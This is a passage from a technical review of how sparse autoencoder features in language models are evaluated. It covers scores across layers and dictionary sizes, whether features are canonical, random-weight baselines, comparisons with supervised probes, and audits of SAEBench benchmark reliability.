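A feature that makes the model produce past-tense verbs may fire before any verb has appeared. If it therefore predicts the tense of the text so far poorly, it has almost no weight in the disentanglement score D. D thus measures how much the features that detect the listed factors mix them. The features that make the model produce those factors may be different ones, and may mix them more or less.

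A causal version of D would use the effects of interventions as the entries of the importance matrix. In the invented steering example from the previous section, the science feature changed the log-odds of science by 3 and of past tense by 1, and the past-tense feature changed them by 0.5 and 2. Applying the formula for $D_i$ to these effects gives 0.19 for the science feature and 0.28 for the past-tense feature, even if each feature predicts only its own factor and so has a $D_i$ of 1 on the usual measure. Mueller and colleagues found a similar gap in real models.

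This version would also have a weakness, because it summarises each feature by its average effect. A copying feature makes a different token more likely in each context, so its average effect would be spread over many tokens and it would score low even though it always performs the same function.

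## Measurements across layers and dictionary sizes

Most results so far come from a single layer and a single dictionary size. No published study seems to compute disentanglement (D), completeness (C) and informativeness (I) for residual stream features layer by layer. Mueller and colleagues calculated all three scores, but only for a middle layer and, when they used sparse shift autoencoders, for the final layer. A fuller study is possible because Gemma Scope includes autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 2 models, and the same labelled sentences would work at any layer.

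Other measurements cover several layers or dictionary sizes and can partly substitute for D, C and I. They include sparse probing, feature absorption, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. None of them measures how many factors a typical feature mixes, as D does.

### The Gemma Scope width series

Karvonen and colleagues ran *SAEBench* on layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, which are roughly a fifth, just under half and three quarters of the way through each model. The dictionaries had about 16,000, 65,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. The paper plots the scores and describes the main trends. The results on how dictionary size affects probing come from an earlier post by Karvonen and colleagues and cover only Gemma-2-2B.

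| Measure | Later layers | Larger dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | no trend stated | better |
| Automated interpretability | no trend stated | better |
| Sparse probing | better | worse at early layers, mixed at later ones |
| Feature absorption | no trend stated | worse |
| Spurious correlation removal | no trend stated | worse |
| Targeted probe perturbation | no trend stated | worse |
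| Unlearning | worse, near zero at layers 19 and 31 | no help at layers 19 and 31 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | no trend stated | no trend stated |

Larger dictionaries improve the two measures that need no labelled factors and worsen three that do. In automated interpretability, a language model describes a feature from examples, and the score measures how well a model can use that description to predict which texts activate the feature. A feature for one jazz musician is easier to describe than a music feature that arbitrarily fails to activate on some texts about music, so the score can rise even as the dictionary loses its general features.

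The probing test covers professions, product categories, sentiment, human and programming languages, and news topics. Most of these are properties of a whole passage, and later layers have had more opportunity to combine information from different tokens. Probing scores may therefore rise in later layers because of the model's activations, not because the autoencoders are better. Comparing each score with that of a probe on the original activations of the same layer would distinguish these explanations.

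In the unlearning test, researchers set biology features to negative values to make the model fail questions about dangerous biology while still answering others. This fails at later layers, possibly because the model has already retrieved the relevant facts. Similarly, Gemma-2-2B has copied first letters to the answer position by about layer 18.

That copying also limited the original absorption test, which had to show that a feature affected the model's answer. To cover every layer, Karvonen and colleagues replaced this step with a geometric one. Let $p$ be the direction of a probe for a letter, and let feature $i$ have activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, where $p$ and $d_i$ have length 1. On a word where the main features for the letter supply less of $p$ than the activation vector contains, the absorption score is

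$$\frac{\sum_{i\in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i\cdot p}{\sum_{i\in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i\cdot p+\sum_{i\in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i\cdot p}$$

If the main feature for S contributes 2 on the word "short" and the feature for "short" contributes 6, the score is 0.75. This version counts partial absorption and absorption by several features at once, which the original test missed. But it doesn't check whether the model uses the absorbing features. With the published settings, it also counts any positive contribution from another active feature, however small, so some of the measured absorption may be chance overlap.

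### A series that varies only the size

Karvonen and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using the same data in the same order. Both loss recovered and automated interpretability scores again rose with size. Absorption got worse in every architecture, though only slightly in Matryoshka. Spurious correlation removal got worse in most architectures but generally improved in Matryoshka.

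The removal test usually sets 20 features to zero, which is 0.5% of the smallest dictionary and 0.03% of the largest. If a factor splits into more features as the dictionary grows, 20 features will cover less of it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with up to 500 features and report that larger dictionaries still did worse unless they were nested. The plot's caption partly contradicts this, since it lists ReLU, which is not nested, as improving with size. In their earlier experiments with TopK, Karvonen and colleagues took the best result from removing 10, 50, 100 or 500 features and found no clear advantage for larger dictionaries.

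On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, Matryoshka had no such advantage in spurious correlation removal. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this model represents professions and demographic attributes less clearly. If so, the effect of dictionary size on the scores depends partly on how well the model represents the factors.

### Reconstruction at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU autoencoders on all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B. The autoencoders had about 16,000 or 65,000 features and target L0 values of 80 or 160. Explained variance for the residual stream was consistently high across the layers.

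The effect on the model's predictions varied much more. When reconstructions replaced the activations, the model kept most of its performance at layers 0 and 1, did markedly worse at layers 2 to 4, and gradually recovered from layer 5 to layer 27. Raising L0 barely changed explained variance but generally improved the predictions. Two layers can therefore have similar explained variance even though the reconstruction at one loses more of the information the model needs.

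He and colleagues suggest that the first layers represent simple local properties, layers 2 to 4 mix them, and later layers have more stable representations. They note that autoencoders trained on MLP outputs show the same dip, which suggests that the cause lies in the model. They did not test this explanation. Alternatively, later layers may amplify errors introduced earlier, since an error at layer 3 passes through 24 more layers and an error at layer 27 passes through none. This would explain the gradual improvement in later layers but not the good results in layers 0 and 1.

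A larger dictionary did not always help. For attention outputs at the same L0, the model's predictions were less stable across layers when the dictionary had 65,000 features than when it had 16,000. At layer 2, the larger dictionary also had unusually low explained variance. He and colleagues propose feature splitting and absorption as causes, but again did not test this directly.

### Meaning, language and script in Gemma 3

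Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, changed one property of a sentence at a time to test what the features at each layer respond to, which reconstruction measures cannot show. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert one into the other without changing a word.

The dataset has 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Each comes with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length. Karne recorded the active features at the last token of each text, in all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B, using dictionaries of 16,384 features with an L0 of 10 to 20. The overlap between two texts is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in at least one.

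| What differs between the texts | Average overlap | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 0.73 | high until a sharp drop near the output |
| Wording | 0.63 | roughly flat |
| Language | 0.50 | high in early layers, declining in the second half |
| Script, language and wording | 0.39 | peak of 0.57 in the lower middle, then a decline |
| Script, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 | |

If each text activates 22 features, about the average at layer 31, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about 12, while 0.13 means they share about five. Many features therefore respond to something that survives translation and rewording, especially in the lower-middle layers. Because overlap is measured between sets of features, it does not show that any single feature tracks a single factor.

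Karne then examined single features at four layers. A feature qualified if it fired on both an English sentence and the Russian paraphrase, and if its automatically generated label described content, such as "Olympic athletes". The table shows how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
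|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In deeper layers, the features were more reliable on English and less reliable on Serbian. The gap between the two Serbian scripts cannot come from meaning or wording, because both are the same in each script. Karne suggests that the model was trained on less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin script, which fits the pattern but remains a conjecture.

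The failure rates overstate how often features miss the factor in their label. Karne checked 60 failures by hand, and the sentence contained the labelled concept in only 58% of them, even counting partial matches. In the rest, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions for some other reason. Selecting features by their response to English and Russian also favours those two languages, although this does not affect the comparison between the Serbian scripts.

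The pattern of overlap across layers stayed similar when Karne changed the dictionary size or the model. With 262,000 features, the curves had nearly the same shape but were uniformly lower. On Llama-3.1-8B, the order was similar, but the average overlap between scripts was 0.48 instead of 0.73. The direction of a trend across layers may therefore carry over to other dictionaries and models even when the scores differ.

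### Candidate causes of layer differences

A common account is that early layers represent the identity of tokens, middle layers represent abstract content, and late layers prepare the next token. The evidence for each part differs:

| Proposed cause | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token identity early | Features in GPT-2 small distinguish word meanings better from about layer 6 onwards | consistent observation, cause not tested |
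| Abstract content in the middle | Overlap between English and Russian peaks there, and changing sentiment works best there | tested for a few factors |
| Next-token prediction late | Features that strongly promote particular output tokens are mostly in late layers | tested by intervention, but not as a cause of score differences |
| Growing activations | Residual stream vectors get longer with depth | growth measured, effect on scores conjectural |

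*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which changing the residual stream in middle layers was more effective at flipping the sentiment of the output token. Karne is cautious about the decline in overlap in late layers because the overlap between unrelated sentences hardly changes there.

Activation size can affect the scores even if the represented factors stay the same. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) cites earlier work which found that residual stream norms grow exponentially over the layers. Suppose that the vectors at a later layer are $c$ times as long but otherwise identical. If the code and the reconstruction grow by the same factor, the loss with an L1 penalty becomes

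$$c^2\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda c\lVert z\rVert_1 = c^2\left(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\frac{\lambda}{c}\lVert z\rVert_1\right)$$

The same $\lambda$ therefore acts like a penalty $c$ times weaker. In the first section's three-token example, the penalty made every feature activation 1 too low, and the explained variance was 0.94. If the vectors were three times as long, each feature activation would still be 1 too low, but the explained variance would rise to 1 − 3/450 = 0.993 with the same three features. Researchers can remove this effect by rescaling the model's activations at each layer before training, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

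If an early layer adds a direction for tense and later layers add much larger vectors, tense accounts for a shrinking share of the variance, and rescaling the activations doesn't change that share. Leaving tense out then adds less to an autoencoder's loss, even if the model still uses it. Makelov and colleagues found a similar problem within one layer, where autoencoders learned fewer features for a property with shorter vectors.

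### Features that persist across layers

It is difficult to follow a feature through the model when each layer has its own autoencoder and dictionary. A multi-layer autoencoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from the residual stream vectors of all layers. Since a layer's contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, one might expect a feature to become active at some layer and stay active.

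*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* instead reports that a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, but that this layer varied from token to token. In larger models, features were active at more layers, which fits the greater similarity between the vectors of neighbouring layers in those models.

A feature can switch off while its factor remains in the residual stream. As other contributions to the stream grow, the feature's activation may fall below its threshold or out of the $k$ largest, even though a probe could still detect the factor. Another feature with a slightly different direction might also start representing the factor instead. To distinguish these cases from a loss of the factor, a researcher would need to label the factor and probe the original activations at each layer.

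### Whether larger dictionaries keep the same features

Comparing dictionary sizes raises the question of whether a correct set of features exists. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders do not find a canonical set of features. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones).

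#### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error fell, the feature supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already represented this information, and adding the feature duplicated it. In that case, they could swap the feature, or a group of related features, for its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

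Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers sorted features by cosine similarity. In GPT-2 small, adding features whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error. The researchers moved step by step from a dictionary of 768 features to one of 12,288 by adding new features and swapping related ones, and both kinds of change improved the reconstruction on average.

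The new features show that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller ones, which suggests they were combinations of those features. To investigate this, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

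Sparsity can favour such combinations. Suppose every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can represent every input with two active at a time. With nine features, one for each pair such as "blue square", only one needs to be active. A larger dictionary may therefore replace the simple features for colour and shape with combined ones. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

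#### A theory of stable features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They assume that each vector is a sum of at most $K$ factor directions, which they call atoms, and that each factor's strength can be recovered from the vector. They also assume that every combination of $K$ factors occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these conditions, no other dictionary can reproduce all the vectors exactly with fewer active features, and a smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least twice as many.

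The colours and shapes do not meet these conditions, because blue and red never occur together. One direction can represent the pair "blue" and "square" perfectly if their strengths are also fixed, but not if their strengths vary independently. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how freely factors combine in a language model.

A second theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small for all the factors. Let $p_i$ be the probability that factor $i$ is present, with factors numbered from most to least common. A dictionary of $m$ features with nearly the lowest possible error recovers factor $i$ if

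$$p_i \geq C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the dictionary size. As the dictionary grows, the sum covers fewer and rarer factors, so the condition becomes easier to meet. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. The theorem requires the right number of active features, and each factor must sometimes occur without any given other factor.

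The theorem's guarantee is weak. If $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of factors it guarantees grows like the square root of $m$. Ignoring the constant, that would be about 64 factors for 4,096 features. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the factors in simulations.

A separate theorem covers hierarchies, in which a specific factor occurs only with a general one. It predicts that large enough dictionaries will have features that fire on both factors. This seems to conflict with feature absorption, which subtracts the strength of the specific factor from the activation of the general feature. But Peng and colleagues assume that the specific factor can be stronger than the general one. When it is, the subtraction would give a negative activation, which the code does not allow. Whether their result applies to a language model therefore depends on the relative strengths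 of the model's factors.

#### Testing the predictions

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts. In the dictionaries with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. Matching features by how they fired, rather than by direction, gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

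When autoencoders with 16,384 features were trained on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of their directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components, the directions of greatest variance. Common features were more likely to match, as the theory predicts.

For hierarchies, the researchers used labels for word prefixes, the locations of cities and biological species. Average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 features at every level. The general feature for the prefix "a" in the Gemini model shows how a factor can disappear and return. The table gives the share of examples with each longer prefix on which this feature fired:

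| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated in most of those cases instead. The largest dictionary had both the general feature and the specific ones. But it also had 128 active features, while the two smaller dictionaries had 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, the dip disappeared. The splitting may therefore have resulted mainly from too few active features (too low an L0).

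#### How far the two accounts conflict

| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | residual stream of GPT-2 small, plus Gemma-2-2B | one vector per text from two embedding models |
| Dictionary sizes | 768 to 98,304, plus 16,384 and 32,768 | 512 to 131,072 |
| L0 in larger dictionaries | falls as their features replace similar ones, rises as new ones are added | rises from 32 to 128, with a control at 128 throughout |
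| Test | effect of adding or swapping features on error | matches between dictionaries, and detection of labelled hierarchies |
| Main conclusion | no unique, complete and atomic set | common features persist and rarer ones join them |

The two sets of results are largely compatible. Both studies found that larger dictionaries contain features that smaller ones lack. The persistent features from a 4,096-feature dictionary also make up only about 2% of the largest dictionary, so most of the largest dictionary's features could still be combinations.

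They disagree about whether these combinations are permanent. Peng and colleagues expect the combinations to separate once the dictionary and L0 are large enough. As evidence, they describe a feature in a small dictionary that mixed mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. The largest dictionary had separate features for these. This comparison uses the largest dictionary's features as stand-ins for atoms, so it cannot show that those features are atomic.

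Persistence does not show that a feature is atomic either, because a mixture can also persist, like the joint feature in the three-factor example. A threshold of 0.7 is also low enough for a mixture to match one of its parts.

The Gemma Scope results seem less favourable to the theory, because absorption was worse in larger dictionaries, up to a million features. Peng and colleagues could reply that these dictionaries are still too small or that their L0 is too low. The second reply has some support, since Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0. But if any failure can be attributed to insufficient size or L0, the theory is difficult to refute. A stronger test would repeat the experiments on residual streams, as Peng and colleagues suggest, using labelled hierarchies and an L0 chosen in advance.

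### What to hold fixed in a comparison

Two dictionaries should be compared at the same L0, and at several values of it. Karvonen and colleagues found that the best L0 for sparse probing varied considerably between layers, so a single value can favour one layer over another. Comparing scores over a range of values shows whether a difference holds throughout or depends on the chosen value.

Autoencoders being compared should be trained on the same data, though larger dictionaries may need more of it. With 500 million tokens and an L0 of 80, the average feature fires about 9.8 million times during training in a dictionary of 4,096 features, but only about 610,000 times in one of 65,536. Longer training also increases absorption, and Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope autoencoders for much longer than the *SAEBench* ones, so a difference in absorption between the two collections is not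 evidence about architecture or size.

The nominal dictionary size can also be misleading if many features never fire. Karvonen and colleagues first reported low absorption for ReLU autoencoders, but after they improved the training, the same architecture had the highest absorption of all. They attribute the earlier result to the large number of dead features.

Some studies change the layer and another variable together. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025), a study of a small eight-layer model, describes autoencoders with 2,688 features for layers 1 and 2, 3,584 for layers 3 to 5, and 4,480 for layers 6 to 8. The larger sizes are meant to suit more complex representations in deeper layers, but any difference between layers 2 and 6 could come from the dictionary size. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues trained their sparse shift autoencoders, but no other type, on the final layer, so the choice of layer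 may explain part of the advantage they found for that type.

The factor list, the labelled examples and the predictor should also stay the same. A larger dictionary produces more chance matches. By the earlier formula, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to about a million features raises the chance level for the mean correlation coefficient from 0.14 to 0.17 with 1,007 samples, and from 0.44 to 0.53 with 100 samples.

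The results also depend on how features are combined across tokens. Karne found that only features from the last token clearly separated related sentences from unrelated ones. Averaging over all tokens gave erratic results across layers, and taking each feature's maximum pushed nearly all overlaps towards 1. *SAEBench* averages over tokens in its probing test, so its trend across layers is not directly comparable with Karne's.

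Researchers who test by selecting or removing features should report results for several numbers of features, because a fixed number covers less of a factor that is split among more features. They should compare dictionary sizes using the effective number of features instead of completeness.

Each layer needs its own reference values. In the earlier example, a reconstruction that raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.1 recovered 98% of the loss, because replacing the activations with zeros gave a loss of 8. At a layer where zeros gave a loss of 13, the same increase would count as 99% recovered. Probing scores also need a reference for each layer, such as the accuracy of a probe on that layer's original activations.

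## Random baselines, supervised baselines and audits of the benchmarks

A score needs a baseline even when the layer and dictionary size are fixed. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2-2B, probes on a single feature of an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder had an average accuracy of 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.50. The same test gave 0.64 for an autoencoder whose encoder kept its random starting weights, so more than half of the improvement over guessing does not depend on training the encoder.

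### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions of each autoencoder:

- With a frozen decoder, every decoder direction keeps its random starting value, and the encoder learns as usual.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move, but its cosine with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

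These restrictions should sharply lower any score that reflects what an autoencoder has learned about the model's factors. Korznikov and colleagues report only small gaps between the baselines and fully trained autoencoders. The baselines scored 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing accuracy, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (RAVEL disentanglement).

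These figures use the best baseline on each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 show this:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | RAVEL disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
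| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder has the best probing scores of the three baselines, but its RAVEL score is close to the 0.5 that trivial interventions can reach. The soft-frozen decoder matches full training on RAVEL but scores far below it when the probe may use five features.

The interpretability score covered 200 features, with 100 texts for each. Half of the texts activate the feature, so random guessing scores 0.5. Sparse autoencoders with a soft-frozen decoder scored almost as well as fully trained ones. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

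Across two architectures and three layers, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each comparison used only three runs of each method, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

RAVEL hardly separates good from bad autoencoders at two of the three layers. On layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, fully trained autoencoders scored about 0.53. One baseline run failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, but still scored 0.485, so similar scores at this layer are weak evidence about the quality of either autoencoder.

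### Whether the soft-frozen decoder is a fair baseline

A fair baseline must be unable to learn what the score is supposed to detect. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder meets this condition. They calculate that the chance of a given factor direction lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 1 in $10^{315}$, so almost certainly no feature can point exactly along that factor.

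A feature can still move a long way towards one. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any factor perpendicular to that starting point, whereas the closest of all the random directions would reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Possible cosine with a perpendicular factor | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | RAVEL disentanglement |
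|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

(The frozen decoder here has uniformly random directions. The one in the earlier table has random directions that match the covariance of the activations, which improves its reconstruction.)

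RAVEL scores drop most when the decoder is frozen completely, although Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little probing and RAVEL scores change between limits of 0.80 and 0.95. Most of the soft-frozen decoder's advantage over a random one therefore seems to come from learning. The soft-frozen decoder probably resembles an ordinary autoencoder early in training more than a random dictionary. In one ordinary JumpReLU run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most decoder directions had barely moved, and ended at 0.86.

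The encoder also learns normally in both decoder baselines, and some scores depend only on the encoder. Chanin showed this with a public Gemma Scope autoencoder. One control shuffled the decoder directions, so each feature had the wrong one. Another had random weights throughout and a threshold that gave the same L0. In the table, sae-probes is a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

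| Score | Trained | Decoder shuffled | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 features | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

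Shuffling the decoder did not change the probing or interpretability scores. A random decoder with a trained encoder is therefore not an untrained baseline for these scores. The frozen encoder is a fairer baseline, and its probing accuracy is lower than that of full training by 0.08 with one feature and 0.12 with five.

The fully random autoencoder did worse than the trained one on all six scores, so the benchmarks can detect some effect of training. The gap in targeted probe perturbation is only about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the trained autoencoder's score. The random autoencoder's probing accuracy of 0.74 is high for random weights, partly because the test uses labels to pick the best five features out of 16,384.

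The work of Korznikov and colleagues therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its headline figures suggest. High probing and interpretability scores can be partly achieved without learning, and a good RAVEL score does not require decoder directions that closely match the factors. They describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing the design with them on each score separately.

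### Untrained language models

Another control randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features even for transformers with random weights.

Autoencoder features from a random transformer can predict known factors because the text itself has structure. A random transformer gives each token its own embedding, so the word "dragon" produces similar vectors wherever it appears, and an autoencoder can learn a feature for it. That feature would predict the fantasy domain in generated sentences, even though the transformer has learned nothing about fantasy.

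A match between a feature and a known factor can come from the input text alone. This risk is greatest for factors that depend on particular words or letters, and smaller for facts such as a city's country, which a randomised model does not encode. Running the same labelled sentences through a randomised copy of the language model would show how much of a D, I or MCC score comes from the text.

### Comparisons with supervised methods

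Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes on autoencoder features with a supervised baseline, ordinary logistic regression, on the 113 datasets that later became sae-probes. According to Chanin's summary, the feature probes did worse when labels were scarce, when some labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data.

These conditions should favour a good dictionary. If one feature already tracked the factor, a few labelled examples would be enough to find it, and a few wrong labels would do little harm. The failure suggests that the features often match the labelled factors only roughly. The dataset's labels may also not match exactly what the model represents, but logistic regression on the activations is trained on the same labels.

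AxBench (2025) gave a similar result for steering. Prompting worked better than autoencoder features, and so did a vector equal to the difference between the average activations with and without a concept. After Arad and colleagues removed features with weak effects on the output, the autoencoder still scored only about half as high as prompting. A 2025 report from Google DeepMind found that autoencoders also did worse than supervised methods on a safety-related probing task, and the team announced that it would give autoencoder research lower priority.

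The usual reply is that a probe or a difference vector can only find a factor that somebody has labelled. An autoencoder trains without labels and may reveal factors that nobody was looking for. This is a real advantage, but neither comparison tests it, because in both the researcher knows the concept in advance and uses that knowledge to choose features.

The argument that sparse autoencoders are meant for discovery does not explain why a feature should track a known factor less well than a probe does. If a dictionary represents familiar factors such as sentiment only approximately, we have little reason to expect its unfamiliar features to be exact. To support the case for discovery, researchers could hide a list of factors from the person inspecting the features and count how many that person finds. Supervised results are still useful as a ceiling, and supervised methods are the better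 choice when the factor is known and labels exist.

### Which SAEBench scores hold up

Chanin audited six of the SAEBench scores in three ways. For repeat noise, each test ran five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two autoencoders that have each had a single run must differ by more than

$$t_{0.025,4}\cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

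before the difference is significant at the 95% level. With three runs of each, the same formula gives about 2.3 $s$. (The paper's text gives 1.6 $s$, which does not follow from its formula.)

Chanin evaluated four autoencoders at 28 points over 1.5 billion tokens to see how the scores change during training. Chanin also used the 35 autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench, where the true directions are known, to measure the rank correlation between each score and the version of MCC that compares directions.

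| Score | Mean | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with planted truth | During training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 | not tested separately | rises |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 | rises |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 | not testable | rises |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | not testable | rises |
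| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 | falls in two of four |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 | falls |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 features | 0.025 | 0.04 | −0.03 | rises |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 features | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 | falls |

RAVEL and automated interpretability need a real language model and real text, so synthetic vectors cannot test them. RAVEL disentanglement, the average of the cause and isolation scores, varies very little between runs, even though each score varies by almost 0.02. Evidently, runs that change the target attribute more often preserve the other attributes less often, so the differences largely cancel in the average.

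Chanin advises against using spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation. The decline in scores during training is not decisive evidence, because training does not always improve the features. It can increase absorption, and in theory it can favour features that mix factors, so a score that measures mixing might fall for good reason. Tests on synthetic data, where the true directions are known, provide stronger evidence. On spurious correlation removal with 10 features, a dictionary built from the true directions scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Across three variants of the synthetic data, the score's correlation with the truth ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each variant had only five trained autoencoders. Targeted probe perturbation with 10 features had no correlation with the truth, and the smallest reliable difference between its scores is larger than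 their average.

This weakens the earlier finding that larger Gemma Scope dictionaries did worse on three scores that use known factors, because two of those scores were spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. The third result, an increase in absorption, does not depend on either. The advantage of Matryoshka autoencoders on these two scores is also less certain.

Even the better scores often fail to distinguish similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each, and calculated 34 scores. Only seven distinguished the variants reliably: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one or five features, and RAVEL disentanglement. The rankings from different scores had an average correlation of 0.44 when the autoencoders had very different designs, but only 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. A small lead on one SAEBench score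 is therefore a poor reason to prefer one design over another.

Of the kinds of score Chanin recommends, only sparse probing also passed the test against planted factors. With 16 features, however, its accuracy exceeded 0.99 for almost every autoencoder, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Like any k-sparse probe, it also does not measure disentanglement.

### An audit based on the trade-off theorem

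Mencattini and colleagues checked the SAEBench scores against their monotonicity theorem, under which stricter limits on L0 and error can force more mixing. They compared pairs of autoencoders in which one was lower than the other on L0 or error and higher on neither. They expected that autoencoder's features to be more polysemantic, and counted how often a score indicated the opposite.

| Score | Pairs against the prediction, TopK | Pairs against the prediction, ReLU |
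|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 89% | 99% |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 73% | 86% |
| Spurious correlation removal | 61% | 86% |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 53% | 86% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse probing | 35% | 71% |

A score unrelated to the prediction would contradict it in about half of the pairs. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no common score clearly tracks polysemanticity, and that automated interpretability, the most expensive score, tracks it worst.

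The theorem concerns the least mixing that any autoencoder could achieve within given limits, so it does not support such a direct test of two particular autoencoders. A score could also pass the test without measuring polysemanticity, because the proof would work for any other property.

The choice of pairs is also a problem. Among dictionaries of the same design and size, a lower L0 normally means a higher error, so few pairs qualify. Most of the qualifying pairs probably compare a larger dictionary with a smaller one. The theorem does not cover these pairs, because a larger dictionary has more room to separate factors. Automated interpretability scores are known to rise with dictionary size, which may largely explain the 89% figure.

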